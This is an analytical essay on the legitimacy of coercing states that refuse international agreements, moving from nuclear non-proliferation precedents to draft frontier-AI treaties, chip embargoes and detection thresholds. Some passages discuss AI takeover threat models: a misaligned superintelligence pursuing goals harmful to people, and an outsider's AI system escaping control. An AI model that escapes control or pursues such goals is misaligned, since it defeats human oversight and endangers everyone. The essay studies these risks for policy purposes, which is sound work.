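Their standard requires that an institution not persist in violating basic human rights, that it provide benefits no workable alternative would provide as well, and that its conduct not grossly contradict its own procedures and goals. Outsiders often cannot check whether an institution meets these requirements, so it must also produce reliable information, be open enough for others to hold it to account, and be able to revise the terms on which it answers to them. An institution can fall short on one requirement and still meet the standard, but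 its claim grows stronger with each one it meets.

For coercion against a hold-out there are four main candidates.

| Who decides | What it may lawfully order against an outsider | Strength as a judge | Weakness as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Anything up to war, if it finds a threat to peace | Authority over every UN member | Each permanent member can protect itself and its friends |
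| Members of the treaty | Limits on their own trade and supplies | Knowledge of the subject, and often their own inspectors | They may profit from penalising the outsider |
| Coalition of democracies | Nothing beyond what each member may do alone | Free press and voters who can punish lies | Answers to its own citizens, not to the people it attacks |
| A single threatened state | Self-defence | Can act quickly | Judges its own case |

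### The Council and the treaty's members

Buchanan and Keohane (2011), in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, applied their standard to the Security Council. They found that it negotiates in secret, no court reviews its decisions, and the permanent members face few consequences for a careless veto. But the best studies of UN peacekeeping find that peacekeeping works, and the Council's own operations have not systematically violated human rights. They concluded that the Council is legitimate but does not have an exclusive right to decide on intervention. It did too little to stop the killing in Rwanda in 1994, and the veto makes reform unlikely, so others may try to build something better if the risks of trying are low. Their examples were massacres and violent coups. The argument is weaker for a hold-out's weapons programme, where the harm has not happened and may never do so.

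The strict view is that only the Council may authorise force, except in self-defence. The main difficulty with this view is the veto, which lets any permanent member protect a friendly hold-out. According to *How Nuclear Weapons Change the Doctrine of Self-Defense* (Weise, 2012), the Council had never authorised force solely over nuclear proliferation. It has not done so since. The political scientist Inis Claude defended the veto by comparing it to a fuse in an electrical circuit. He thought that when great powers are in sharp conflict, it is safer for the Council to stop working than to order a war that one of them opposes.

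The strict view can also hold even if the Council judges badly. If several bodies could each authorise a war, a government would need only one of them to agree, and it would go to the most willing. Requiring the consent of one particular body reduces the number of mistaken wars even if that body is no wiser than the others. It also means that some justified actions never happen, as in Rwanda.

Treaty members are better suited to decide on trade measures than on the use of force. Under the Montreal Protocol, they already judge whether an outsider complies well enough to be exempt from the trade ban, and they can undo the damage if they make a mistake. They have no authority of their own to use force, because joining a treaty gives states no new right to attack an outsider, however many of them join.

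### Making both sides answer for their claims

Few governments have ever paid a penalty for starting a war on false evidence, or for blocking action that would have prevented a disaster. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, tried to change both. Their proposal applies to military action against harm that is neither happening nor imminent, and it would work as follows:

1. A state that wants to act signs a contract with a diverse group of other states, in which it accepts the rules below.
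2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council, and agrees in advance to let an impartial body review the action afterwards.
3. If the Council approves, the state acts.
4. The impartial body checks whether both supporters and opponents had made accurate statements, and whether the force was proportionate.
5. If the review goes against the state that acted, it pays compensation and loses much of its say over any territory it occupies. If the review vindicates it, the states that opposed the action can be made to help pay for reconstruction or to keep the peace.
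6. If the Council blocks the action, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

A powerful state might lose the review and refuse to pay, so it would hand over money to a third party beforehand, as the United States and Iran did in the 1981 settlement of their hostage crisis. The Council could also agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that a permanent member could not veto a review of its own conduct.

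Under these rules the United States would have deposited money before invading Iraq, and would probably have lost it. That risk might have made its officials examine the evidence more carefully. Buchanan and Keohane wrote while the search for weapons was still going on, and thought that finding none would strengthen their case, because people would be less likely to believe the next government that raised such an alarm. They also gave powerful states a financial reason to accept the scheme. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved, while the United States was paying more than 80% of the cost of the war in Iraq.

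The penalty for obstruction is harder to apply fairly. If the evidence points to a 47% chance of guilt, a government has good reason to vote against a war, but in nearly half of such cases the programme will turn out to be real. Judging governments only by what the soldiers found would punish sensible caution, so reviewers would have to consider what each government could reasonably have believed when it voted. If the opponents prevent action, there is no captured laboratory to inspect, so a government that was wrong to block it might never be found out.

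Critics also doubt that the scheme would limit the harm of war. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, reimagined the invasion of Iraq as a war that had met the proposed conditions. He concluded that better procedures would probably not have prevented enough of the suffering that followed, because people occupied over something their government might have done later have reason to resent the occupation. Buchanan replied to earlier critics that they assumed governments would behave as they do now, although the penalties would change their incentives. Nobody can test that reply until such a scheme exists, and the scheme would depend on the consent of the states with the most to lose from it.

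The coalition of democracies has found the least support, and by 2011 its own designers, Buchanan and Keohane, were sceptical of it. Democracies might present their own interests as humanitarian concern, and their voters might give little weight to foreign deaths. Russia and China would see the coalition as an alliance against them, and might stop cooperating on trade or the climate. One draft treaty for a "concert of democracies" also obliged its members not to use force against each other, so they would have been exempt from the force they could use against others. Such a coalition would also not have settled whether to invade Iraq, since Britain and Australia joined the invasion while France, Germany and Canada refused.

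Buchanan and Keohane preferred an arrangement in which an elected government authorises chosen states in advance to intervene if someone overthrows it by force. This respects consent. Because it depends on consent, however, it is no use against a hold-out, since a government that refuses to sign a treaty is unlikely to authorise an invasion of its own territory.

### Exceptions for a threatened state

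When the Council will not act, a state that believes itself in danger may claim the right to decide alone whether to use force. In *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004) rejected any such general right. It would permit many more wars, in cases where reasonable people disagree about the facts and frightened governments reason badly. It would also make rivals lawful targets for each other. If India may attack Pakistan because Pakistan might attack later, Pakistan has a reason to attack first. Governments could also abuse the right, and Luban thought American leaders had made their claims about Iraq's weapons in bad faith. But he gave more weight to the other objections because they hold even when everyone is honest.

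Luban allowed a narrow exception for serious threats from rogue states. His model was Germany under Hitler, who had praised violence and advocated aggression for years, and had acted on those views, before Britain and France went to war. Only the state under threat may use the exception, so Luban thought it probably did not cover the American invasion of Iraq. The danger must be physical, not economic, and must come from deliberate acts by the state against which force is used. The exception therefore probably does not cover a government whose laboratory is merely careless.

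Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, thought Luban had underrated the danger of making rivals fear each other. When states expect each other not to strike first, waiting is usually safe, and each state that waits makes waiting safer for the rest. Once governments announce that they will strike first, waiting becomes risky, and each state's fear increases the others'. Shue made an exception for terrorists who intend to kill regardless of what others do, since threats cannot make them more dangerous. But he warned that attacking people wrongly taken for such terrorists would give them a reason to become dangerous. The same should apply to states. If more than half of the flagged states are harmless, every harmless state that might be flagged has a reason to arm.

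The political scientist Michael Doyle offered a more flexible test in 2008. As Banta summarises it, a government should weigh four things:

- lethality, or how much harm it expects;
- likelihood, judged from the other state's threats, past aggression, power and type of government;
- legitimacy, which covers the traditional conditions of a just war, such as proportionality;
- legality, which covers both the target's past breaches of law and the attacker's efforts to work within it.

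In Doyle's test, a high score on one criterion can make up for a lower score on another. A state that joined a treaty and cheated has broken more law than a state that never joined, so the test should, oddly, protect an honest hold-out somewhat better than a dishonest member. The test's flexibility is also a weakness, because the attacker does the scoring. In 2003 American officials could have scored Iraq high on both lethality and likelihood. This is why Doyle, much like Buchanan and Keohane, wanted states to submit to review.

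Weise's rule for nuclear programmes leaves less to the attacker's judgement. A state could strike only if the programme was illegal, if it was itself specifically threatened, and if it was honouring its own duties on non-proliferation and disarmament. It would also have to go to the Council first, and could then act if the Council failed to vote, or if nine members supported force and a permanent member vetoed it. The Council condition would not have blocked the war in Iraq, because the sponsors withdrew their resolution before a vote. The attacking government would then have judged the other conditions itself, including whether Iraq had an illegal nuclear programme, which it had already got wrong. Another weak point is the claim that customary law forbids even states outside the NPT to build nuclear weapons. India has always rejected that claim, and the International Court of Justice has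 never accepted it.

### When enforcers spare their friends

Many likely enforcers would struggle to meet Weise's condition that an attacker keep its own promises. The five recognised nuclear powers promised in the NPT to negotiate towards disarmament but still have their arsenals. Israel has bombed reactors in two NPT states and has never opened Dimona to inspectors, although the Security Council asked it to in resolution 487. The United States punished India for testing a bomb and later secured India's exemption from the supply ban.

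Treating states differently can be fair. A raid on North Korea might start a nuclear war, so it can be reasonable to leave it alone and act against a weaker state. But governments notice the pattern, and if a state is safe once it has a bomb and in danger while it is building one, it has a reason to build the bomb quickly.

Favouritism is harder to defend, and it also produces more errors. Suppose an enforcer accepts weak proof against its rivals, so it catches 90% of their programmes but also flags 30% of the harmless states. It demands strong proof against its friends, so it catches only 20% of their programmes and flags 1% of the harmless states. If 1 state in 10 in each group has a programme, only 25% of the flagged rivals have one, while 80% of the friends' programmes go undetected. Critics who accuse an enforcer of double standards are therefore partly accusing it of getting its facts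 wrong.

Whether selective enforcement makes otherwise justified coercion wrong depends on the reason for coercing. If the reason is danger to others, selective enforcement mostly does not make it wrong, because excusing an ally's careless laboratory does not make the hold-out's any safer. If the reason is fair play, selective enforcement matters more, because the hold-out owes restraint only in return for everyone else's. Each ally that members excuse weakens their claim on the hold-out, and if they excuse enough allies, there is no common burden left for it to share.

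The damage to the enforcing institution is greater. In the 1990s the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, relaxed its conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Buchanan and Keohane cite this as a failure to live up to its own standards, which counts against an institution's right to rule. One exemption does not destroy that right, but a settled pattern of exemptions gives states good reason to stop taking the institution's decisions on trust. Its next action may still be justified, but only on evidence that governments it does not favour can check for themselves.

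## How draft AI agreements would treat non-members

As of early December 2026, no binding global agreement limits frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). Researchers have been drafting such agreements since 2023, and most drafts cover what members could do to a state that refuses to join.

### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, during a state visit by Xi Jinping to Washington, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither limits what either country may build. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". The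 names differ because President Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" instead. The draft treaties use "super intelligence" more narrowly, for machines that far outperform people at thinking.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a US-China dialogue on AI had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that they planned to continue the talks in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time that year.

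In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to coordinate on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate worldwide. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. But a promise between companies does not bind governments, and developers in other countries could continue regardless. The nearest thing to an international AI treaty is a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable AI systems may be.

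### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. It has published two versions of a treaty meant to prevent this. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) appeared that November. MIRI offers the text as an illustration and admits it is not well versed in international law.

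Scher and colleagues worry about outsiders because a halt by the leading countries would help only for a limited time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI therefore treats safety from superintelligence as a weakest-link good, since a single project anywhere could undo the benefits of everyone else's restraint.

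Both versions ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Members must report runs above 10²² FLOP and let inspectors monitor them. They must also move any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, about 130 H100s, costing about $4 million, would reach it in three months.

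The ban would cover projects far smaller than those the largest companies run today, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Article II would require members to assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Read literally, this would include a non-member that used as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 to train a model for a translation service.

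### Chips, inspections and spying

Article I commits each member to prevent superintelligence projects on its own territory. When other members take "reasonable measures" against a project in a non-member state, it must assist them or at least not impede them. The draft does not define "reasonable". MIRI's *Summary* confirms that the agreement does not oblige anyone to enforce the ban on non-signatories. Even so, standing aside could be very difficult for a member allied with the non-member. If Russia joined and North Korea did not, Russia would be bound not to obstruct a reasonable attack on North Korean data centres, despite having promised to help North Korea if it were attacked.

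Article I also allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Articles V and VII let members keep their large clusters if they accept continuous inspection. Article I cannot bind outsiders, so the treaty limits their supply of chips. Under Article VI, members may sell AI chips to one another while the treaty's agency tracks them, but sales to outsiders of AI chips or the machines that make them carry a "presumption of denial".

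The restrictions go beyond AI hardware. Members would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including smartphone processors. Outsiders could still rent computing power in members' data centres, where inspectors would watch for banned training. MIRI notes that members could also cut off this access and online access to existing AI models.

In its commentary, *If Anyone Builds It* argues that one reason to join is that members can make and own chips "without a protective response from other states". This phrase refers to the sanctions, sabotage and attacks that Article XII permits. By Nozick's test this is a threat, not an offer, because countries can already own AI chips without expecting to be bombed.

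Article X, on intelligence, requires members to use their satellites, intercepts and other technical means to check on one another, and forbids them to hide from such checks. It encourages members to help detect dangerous AI work in non-member states, but does not require it. MIRI thought a requirement unnecessary because fear of superintelligence would give every government enough reason to look. Members must also offer asylum to people who report violations or other activities that seriously risk human extinction, and the wording is broad enough to include an engineer from a non-member state. The treaty's council may ask a non-member for information, but the non-member has no duty to answer or to admit inspectors.

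### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft applies to any "State or other actor", whether or not it has joined. If there is "credible evidence" that a state is working on superintelligence, or is about to start, a single member may take what the draft calls Protective Actions without prior approval. The draft does not define credible evidence, and the acting member judges whether it exists.

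The permitted measures include cyberattacks that sabotage a project, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware and its supporting facilities. Members should use these only as a last resort, after trying measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. But they may skip these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", and a government that fears an imminent training run could describe almost any case that way.

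Article XII also limits what the attacker may do. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must keep civilian harm low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not annex or permanently occupy territory, or use the action as a pretext for changing another country's government. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when the treaty's agency certifies that the work has ended, when the target is verified to have surrendered or destroyed the relevant assets, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate, impose sanctions or treat the action as aggression.

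The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that a member acted wrongly, it can demand extra monitoring, require the member to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against that member. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme for preventive force was stricter because its checks began before the attack.

A suspected member is much better protected than a suspected outsider. Under Article XI, a member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and an inspection may clear it. Only members can use this procedure. An outsider has no right to a hearing before an attack and cannot complain to the council that a member misused Article XII.

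The legal basis is also weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which it claims may require "pre-emptive actions". But the draft requires work on superintelligence to be imminent, not an attack. A strike on a data centre whose owner is about to start training is therefore closer to preventive than pre-emptive force. MIRI could answer that the training run is itself the attack, because a superintelligence might leave nobody a chance to respond. Defenders of the strikes on Iran have used a similar last-chance argument. MIRI's version would be strongest if governments knew which run would produce a superintelligence, but *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

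The promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression binds only members. A non-member keeps its protection under the UN Charter, and the Security Council could still condemn an attack on it.

MIRI's precedents for Article XII include sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases also differ from enforcing a treaty against non-members, because Iran and Iraq both belonged to the NPT and the Security Council had ordered the sanctions.

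### Who governs, and on what terms others join

The two versions differ most on the council. On the If Anyone Builds It website, the Executive Council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. It decides mostly by majority, with no vetoes. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the only initial members. They may add others, but the two must agree on every decision. MIRI describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of those two countries.

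When reviewing a Protective Action, the council could find against the United States or China under majority rule. The consensus rule would apparently let either country block a finding against itself, so the two states best able to attack a non-member would be the hardest to hold to account.

The later version also changes the terms for other states. A medium-sized training run in any member country, such as India or Brazil, would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both on site. In the earlier version, the country would report the run to the agency, and 30 days without a reply would normally count as approval. The later version also lets the council amend the agreement by itself, while the earlier one lets any member block an amendment. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because it reflects who leads in AI and keeps the agreement quick to adjust.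 But India, which rejected the NPT's division of states into two classes, would have a stronger complaint here. Under Rawls's and Klosko's tests of fairness, terms like these would weaken the members' claim that a state refusing to join was a free rider.

Taiwan may be unable to join, but the agreement could hardly work without it, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Both versions of the draft suggest following the arrangement Taiwan already has for nuclear material. Taiwan is not in the NPT, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. MIRI suggests that Taiwan make a similar declaration on AI and open its facilities to inspectors.

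However, the suggestion appears only in the commentary. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the articles have no exemption for non-members that comply. If members counted Taiwan as a non-member, sales of chip-making equipment to TSMC would face the presumption of denial. Under the later version, lifting that presumption might require the consent of China, which claims Taiwan as its territory.

Under Article XV, a member must give 12 months' notice to leave. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and Article XII still applies to it after it leaves. MIRI cites the Resolution 1718 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, but the Security Council imposed those, not the treaty's members.

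### Earlier proposals

The first detailed designs, from 2023 and 2024, relied mostly on trade restrictions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies, against agreed safety standards. States would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling specialised hardware to those jurisdictions. Certification could require a state to adopt both restrictions, so each newly certified country would add to the pressure on those still uncertified, as new members did under the Montreal Protocol.

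The import ban has no counterpart in MIRI's draft. It would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell whether an AI system helped to design a chair. A similar difficulty ended the plan to ban goods made with CFCs. In 2024, Huw Roberts and colleagues doubted that governments would create strong new central bodies for AI, and preferred to strengthen the existing ones. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators or an international standards body, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A certificate would therefore prove little about the most dangerous systems.

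*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a coalition led by the United States. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and keep outsiders from undercutting them, mainly through controls on chip exports and cloud computing. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. India's 1974 nuclear test, which relied on foreign help, shows the risk of such sharing. China's place in the coalition is a harder problem, because Beijing would see a group of American allies that controls the chip supply much as countries without a nuclear industry saw the early Nuclear Suppliers Group.

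Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty included a global cap on the computing power used to train an AI system, a forerunner of MIRI's thresholds. Its main provisions also covered emergency plans, whistleblower protection, and negotiations on an agency to enforce the treaty, but included no specific penalty for countries that did not join. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that computing power is a poor guide to risk because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues accept that this happens and cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their agreement therefore also bans research that improves the algorithms, which makes it more demanding for prospective members.

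### Sabotage, and a treaty with an exit

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence rather than a treaty. They argued that the great powers already deter one another from making a bid for AI dominance, because each could wreck the others' projects through means ranging from covert interference with training to cyberattacks on power supplies and strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It has no members, so a country cannot make itself safe by joining. The strategy also includes keeping AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

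Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied that year that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual and easy to misread. They added that sabotage might only delay a project, whereas a nuclear reply would destroy it. MIRI's Article XII describes similar conduct but adds rules about when to start, what to target and when to stop. It is uncertain whether such rules would restrain a frightened government, but a government under attack could at least know what would end the attack.

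Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise shared by the proposals to keep other countries from obtaining AI. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that such policies are hard to enforce and concentrate power, and that societies should instead become more resilient to misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that resilience will not be enough, because some AI-enabled weapons, perhaps biological ones, may be far cheaper to use than to defend against.

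Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how such an agreement should end. He assumed that the NATO countries and China had signed, that a few less capable states had not, and that the signatories would press those states to join. He recommended a fixed term. An organisation set up at the start would then specify the conditions under which members could safely resume development.

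Finke also treats an outsider that catches up as a reason for members to leave. His example is a non-signatory that was far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, and begins to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so he proposed four months' notice for withdrawal to let members stay ahead. That is shorter than the notice in most treaties and a third of MIRI's period. The rule keeps the agreement from binding members while a rival overtakes them, but one determined hold-out could end the whole agreement.

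| Design | What triggers action | Measure | Who decides | Way back in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | A jurisdiction has no certificate | Bans on imports made with AI and on exports of AI hardware | The new organisation certifies; states apply the bans | Meet the standards |
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Training above the cap | No specific penalty for outsiders in the main provisions | An agency still to be negotiated | Join |
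| O'Keefe, 2024 | An outsider could undercut members' rules | Controls on chips and cloud computing | The coalition's governments | Join and regulate AI at home |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | A rival's bid for AI dominance | Sabotage, up to strikes | Each rival for itself | Stop the project |
| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Non-membership for chips; credible evidence of work on superintelligence for force | Denial of chips; sanctions, sabotage, strikes | An international agency on chips; any one member on force, with a majority-vote review later | Join, or end the work |
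| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | The same | The same | The United States and China on chips; any one member on force, with a review by those two | Join on terms the two can change, or end the work |
| Finke, 2026 | An outsider nears the members' level | Pressure to sign; members may withdraw | Each member for itself | Sign |

Trager's design is the easiest for an excluded government to satisfy, because certification depends mainly on the rules a jurisdiction enforces. Taiwan could in principle qualify without being recognised as a state. MIRI's design is the hardest on a government that stops its project but still refuses to join. Members would have to stop attacking it but would continue to deny it chips.

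## Whether pressure on an AI hold-out could work

Trade bans, sanctions and air strikes have had mixed results against other hold-outs, and these cases suggest what pressure over AI would need to work. Members of an AI agreement must care enough about the last outsider to accept the losses that come with pressing it, and they must control something it cannot get elsewhere. They must detect forbidden work while they can still stop it. The outsider must believe the threat and be weak enough to give way, and the pressure must end the work rather than drive it into hiding. An agreement on AI would meet some of these conditions today, but most of them are becoming harder to meet.

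### How much one outsider matters

Scher and colleagues treat superintelligence as a weakest-link problem. In their view, an outsider could build a superintelligence, it would pursue goals harmful to people, and nobody could contain it.

People have questioned each part. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which slows everything down. They also cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, in which she found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that such speculation may be like gorillas wondering how humans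 could defeat them. Their reply is a good reason for caution but not evidence that a takeover would succeed.

Much of the case holds up under moderate doubt. Someone who gives each of its three parts an even chance, assuming the earlier parts are true, arrives at a 1 in 8 (12.5%) risk of extinction, above the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. If the chance for each part is instead 1 in 10, the risk is 1 in 1,000, and a person who believed that would accept far less coercion to prevent it.

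The treaty could also make the last outsider more dangerous. If one of the outsider's AI systems escaped control, members that had stopped racing would have nothing comparable to use against it, whereas if every country were racing, other advanced systems might help to contain it.

Many other harms depend mainly on total activity across countries. Scher and colleagues list economic disruption from rapid automation, large-scale cyberattacks, propaganda and mass surveillance, and think humanity could probably survive them. If nine countries in ten limited the uses of AI that cause these harms, they would avoid much of the damage, and forcing the tenth to join might do them more harm than leaving it out. Biological weapons fall in between, because one released model could help terrorists anywhere, though they would still need materials and a laboratory.

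The hold-out's own beliefs matter as much as the members'. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk, pointed out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders too. A government that accepted this would have no private gain to protect. The hold-outs that matter are those that doubt the danger and expect wealth or military power. Scher compared the CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock value of $4 trillion, but these figures measure different things, and he put the real difference between the industries at roughly thirtyfold. That is still a far larger incentive than the ozone treaty's members had to outweigh, so changing a government's mind about the danger may achieve more than raising the penalty.

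### What members could withhold

An outsider needs specialised chips to train a large model, and few companies can make them. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Scher guessed that about three factories in the world make the main processors, so inspectors could track what leaves them. India was able to copy a Canadian reactor when its suppliers cut it off, but new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature.

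As with leakage under the ozone ban, members would have a reason to carry out this threat, because selling chips to a hold-out would supply the project they feared. But the embargo depends on a handful of supplier governments. If one of them stayed out, or if China stayed out and expanded its own chip industry, a hold-out would have another place to buy chips.

An embargo stops new sales but leaves a country with the chips it already has. Barnett (2026), a MIRI researcher, warns in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may be missing from the records investigators would use to trace them, and that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips. Most computing power is in a few large data centres, but a small share of the world's chips can be enough for a dangerous project. AI chips typically last only a few years, so an embargo would weaken an outsider gradually.

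Nobody can take back published models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. The largest open models take up about one terabyte each. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. MIRI's draft therefore leaves existing models in use and limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

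Barnett does not class existing systems as catastrophically dangerous, but he is concerned about a future model that can do much of the work of AI research. A hold-out with such a model could keep improving its AI methods on a small stock of chips, and an embargo would then lose most of its effect.

### Whether members would notice in time

Members cannot send inspectors into a state that refuses them, so they would rely on satellites, intercepted messages, sales records and informers. Large data centres are easy to find this way because they use so much electricity. One H100 chip uses about as much as an average home, so 50,000 use as much as a fair-sized town. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 such chips. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100.

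Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because better methods of distributed training could let many small sites train a model together. Tracking helps more with chips sold after it begins than with older ones.

The limits in MIRI's treaty leave a margin for hidden work because a small secret cluster would take a long time to reach the banned level. At 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s would reach the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ban.

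Better algorithms shrink this margin. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After *t* years, 10²² FLOP achieves what 10²² × 3ᵗ FLOP achieved at the start, so the gap closes when

3ᵗ = 100, or t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, the gap closes in 2.6 years. Sixteen chips running for a week could then produce a model as capable as those the ban was written to stop, while staying below the reporting line. The treaty's agency could tighten the limits, but halving the permitted cluster to eight chips would delay this by only about seven and a half months if the computation needed falls threefold a year.

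MIRI set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the level at which it expects danger, so a model at that line is not necessarily dangerous. If the first dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a project would need about 32,000 H100s to train it in a year at the speed MIRI assumes. Intelligence services could probably find a project of that size. The last two columns below show how long better algorithms would take to reduce the number of chips to sizes that are harder to detect.

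| Yearly fall in computation needed | Hundredfold gap closes | 1,000 chips are enough | 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 10 months | 1.4 years |

Members pressing an AI hold-out might have only three or four years before they could no longer tell whether it had complied, and sanctions usually take longer than that to work. The Security Council took eleven years to go from its first sanctions on North Korea to its harshest, and North Korea kept its weapons. Once members could not verify compliance, they could not honestly promise to lift the penalty in return for it, and that promise is the main reason for a government to give in. They would also accuse more innocent states, because weaker evidence produces more false alarms.

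Barnett cites estimates of the rate that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. MIRI based its limits on the methods of mid-2025, so the hundredfold gap closed during 2026 at the fastest of these rates and would last until late 2029 at the slowest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that models trained on a fixed budget improved by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year on its scale of ability, with a median of about 0.4. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years' progress at the usual rate.

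*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold algorithmic progress a year but suggests that much of the measured gain may come from developers' growing computing budgets rather than a steady supply of new ideas. If so, an outsider with few chips would improve its algorithms more slowly, and an embargo would delay it longer than the table shows. A research ban among members would probably slow progress too, though an outsider could still use everything members had already published.

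### Hold-outs with nuclear weapons

A state with nuclear weapons can refuse an AI agreement with much less risk of attack than a state without them. Members could keep chips from North Korea, but bombing its data centres might start a nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which relies on the threat of sabotage, concedes that making the steps of escalation clear deters little if rogue regimes acquire large numbers of AI chips. An embargo on such a state therefore has to keep the chips from reaching it in the first place.

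The United States and China are a different problem, because no agreement would achieve much without both. Each has nuclear weapons and a market that other countries need. If a trade war was not a credible way to bring the United States back into the Paris agreement, it is even less likely to work over AI, which is probably worth more to the country than being able to emit carbon cheaply.

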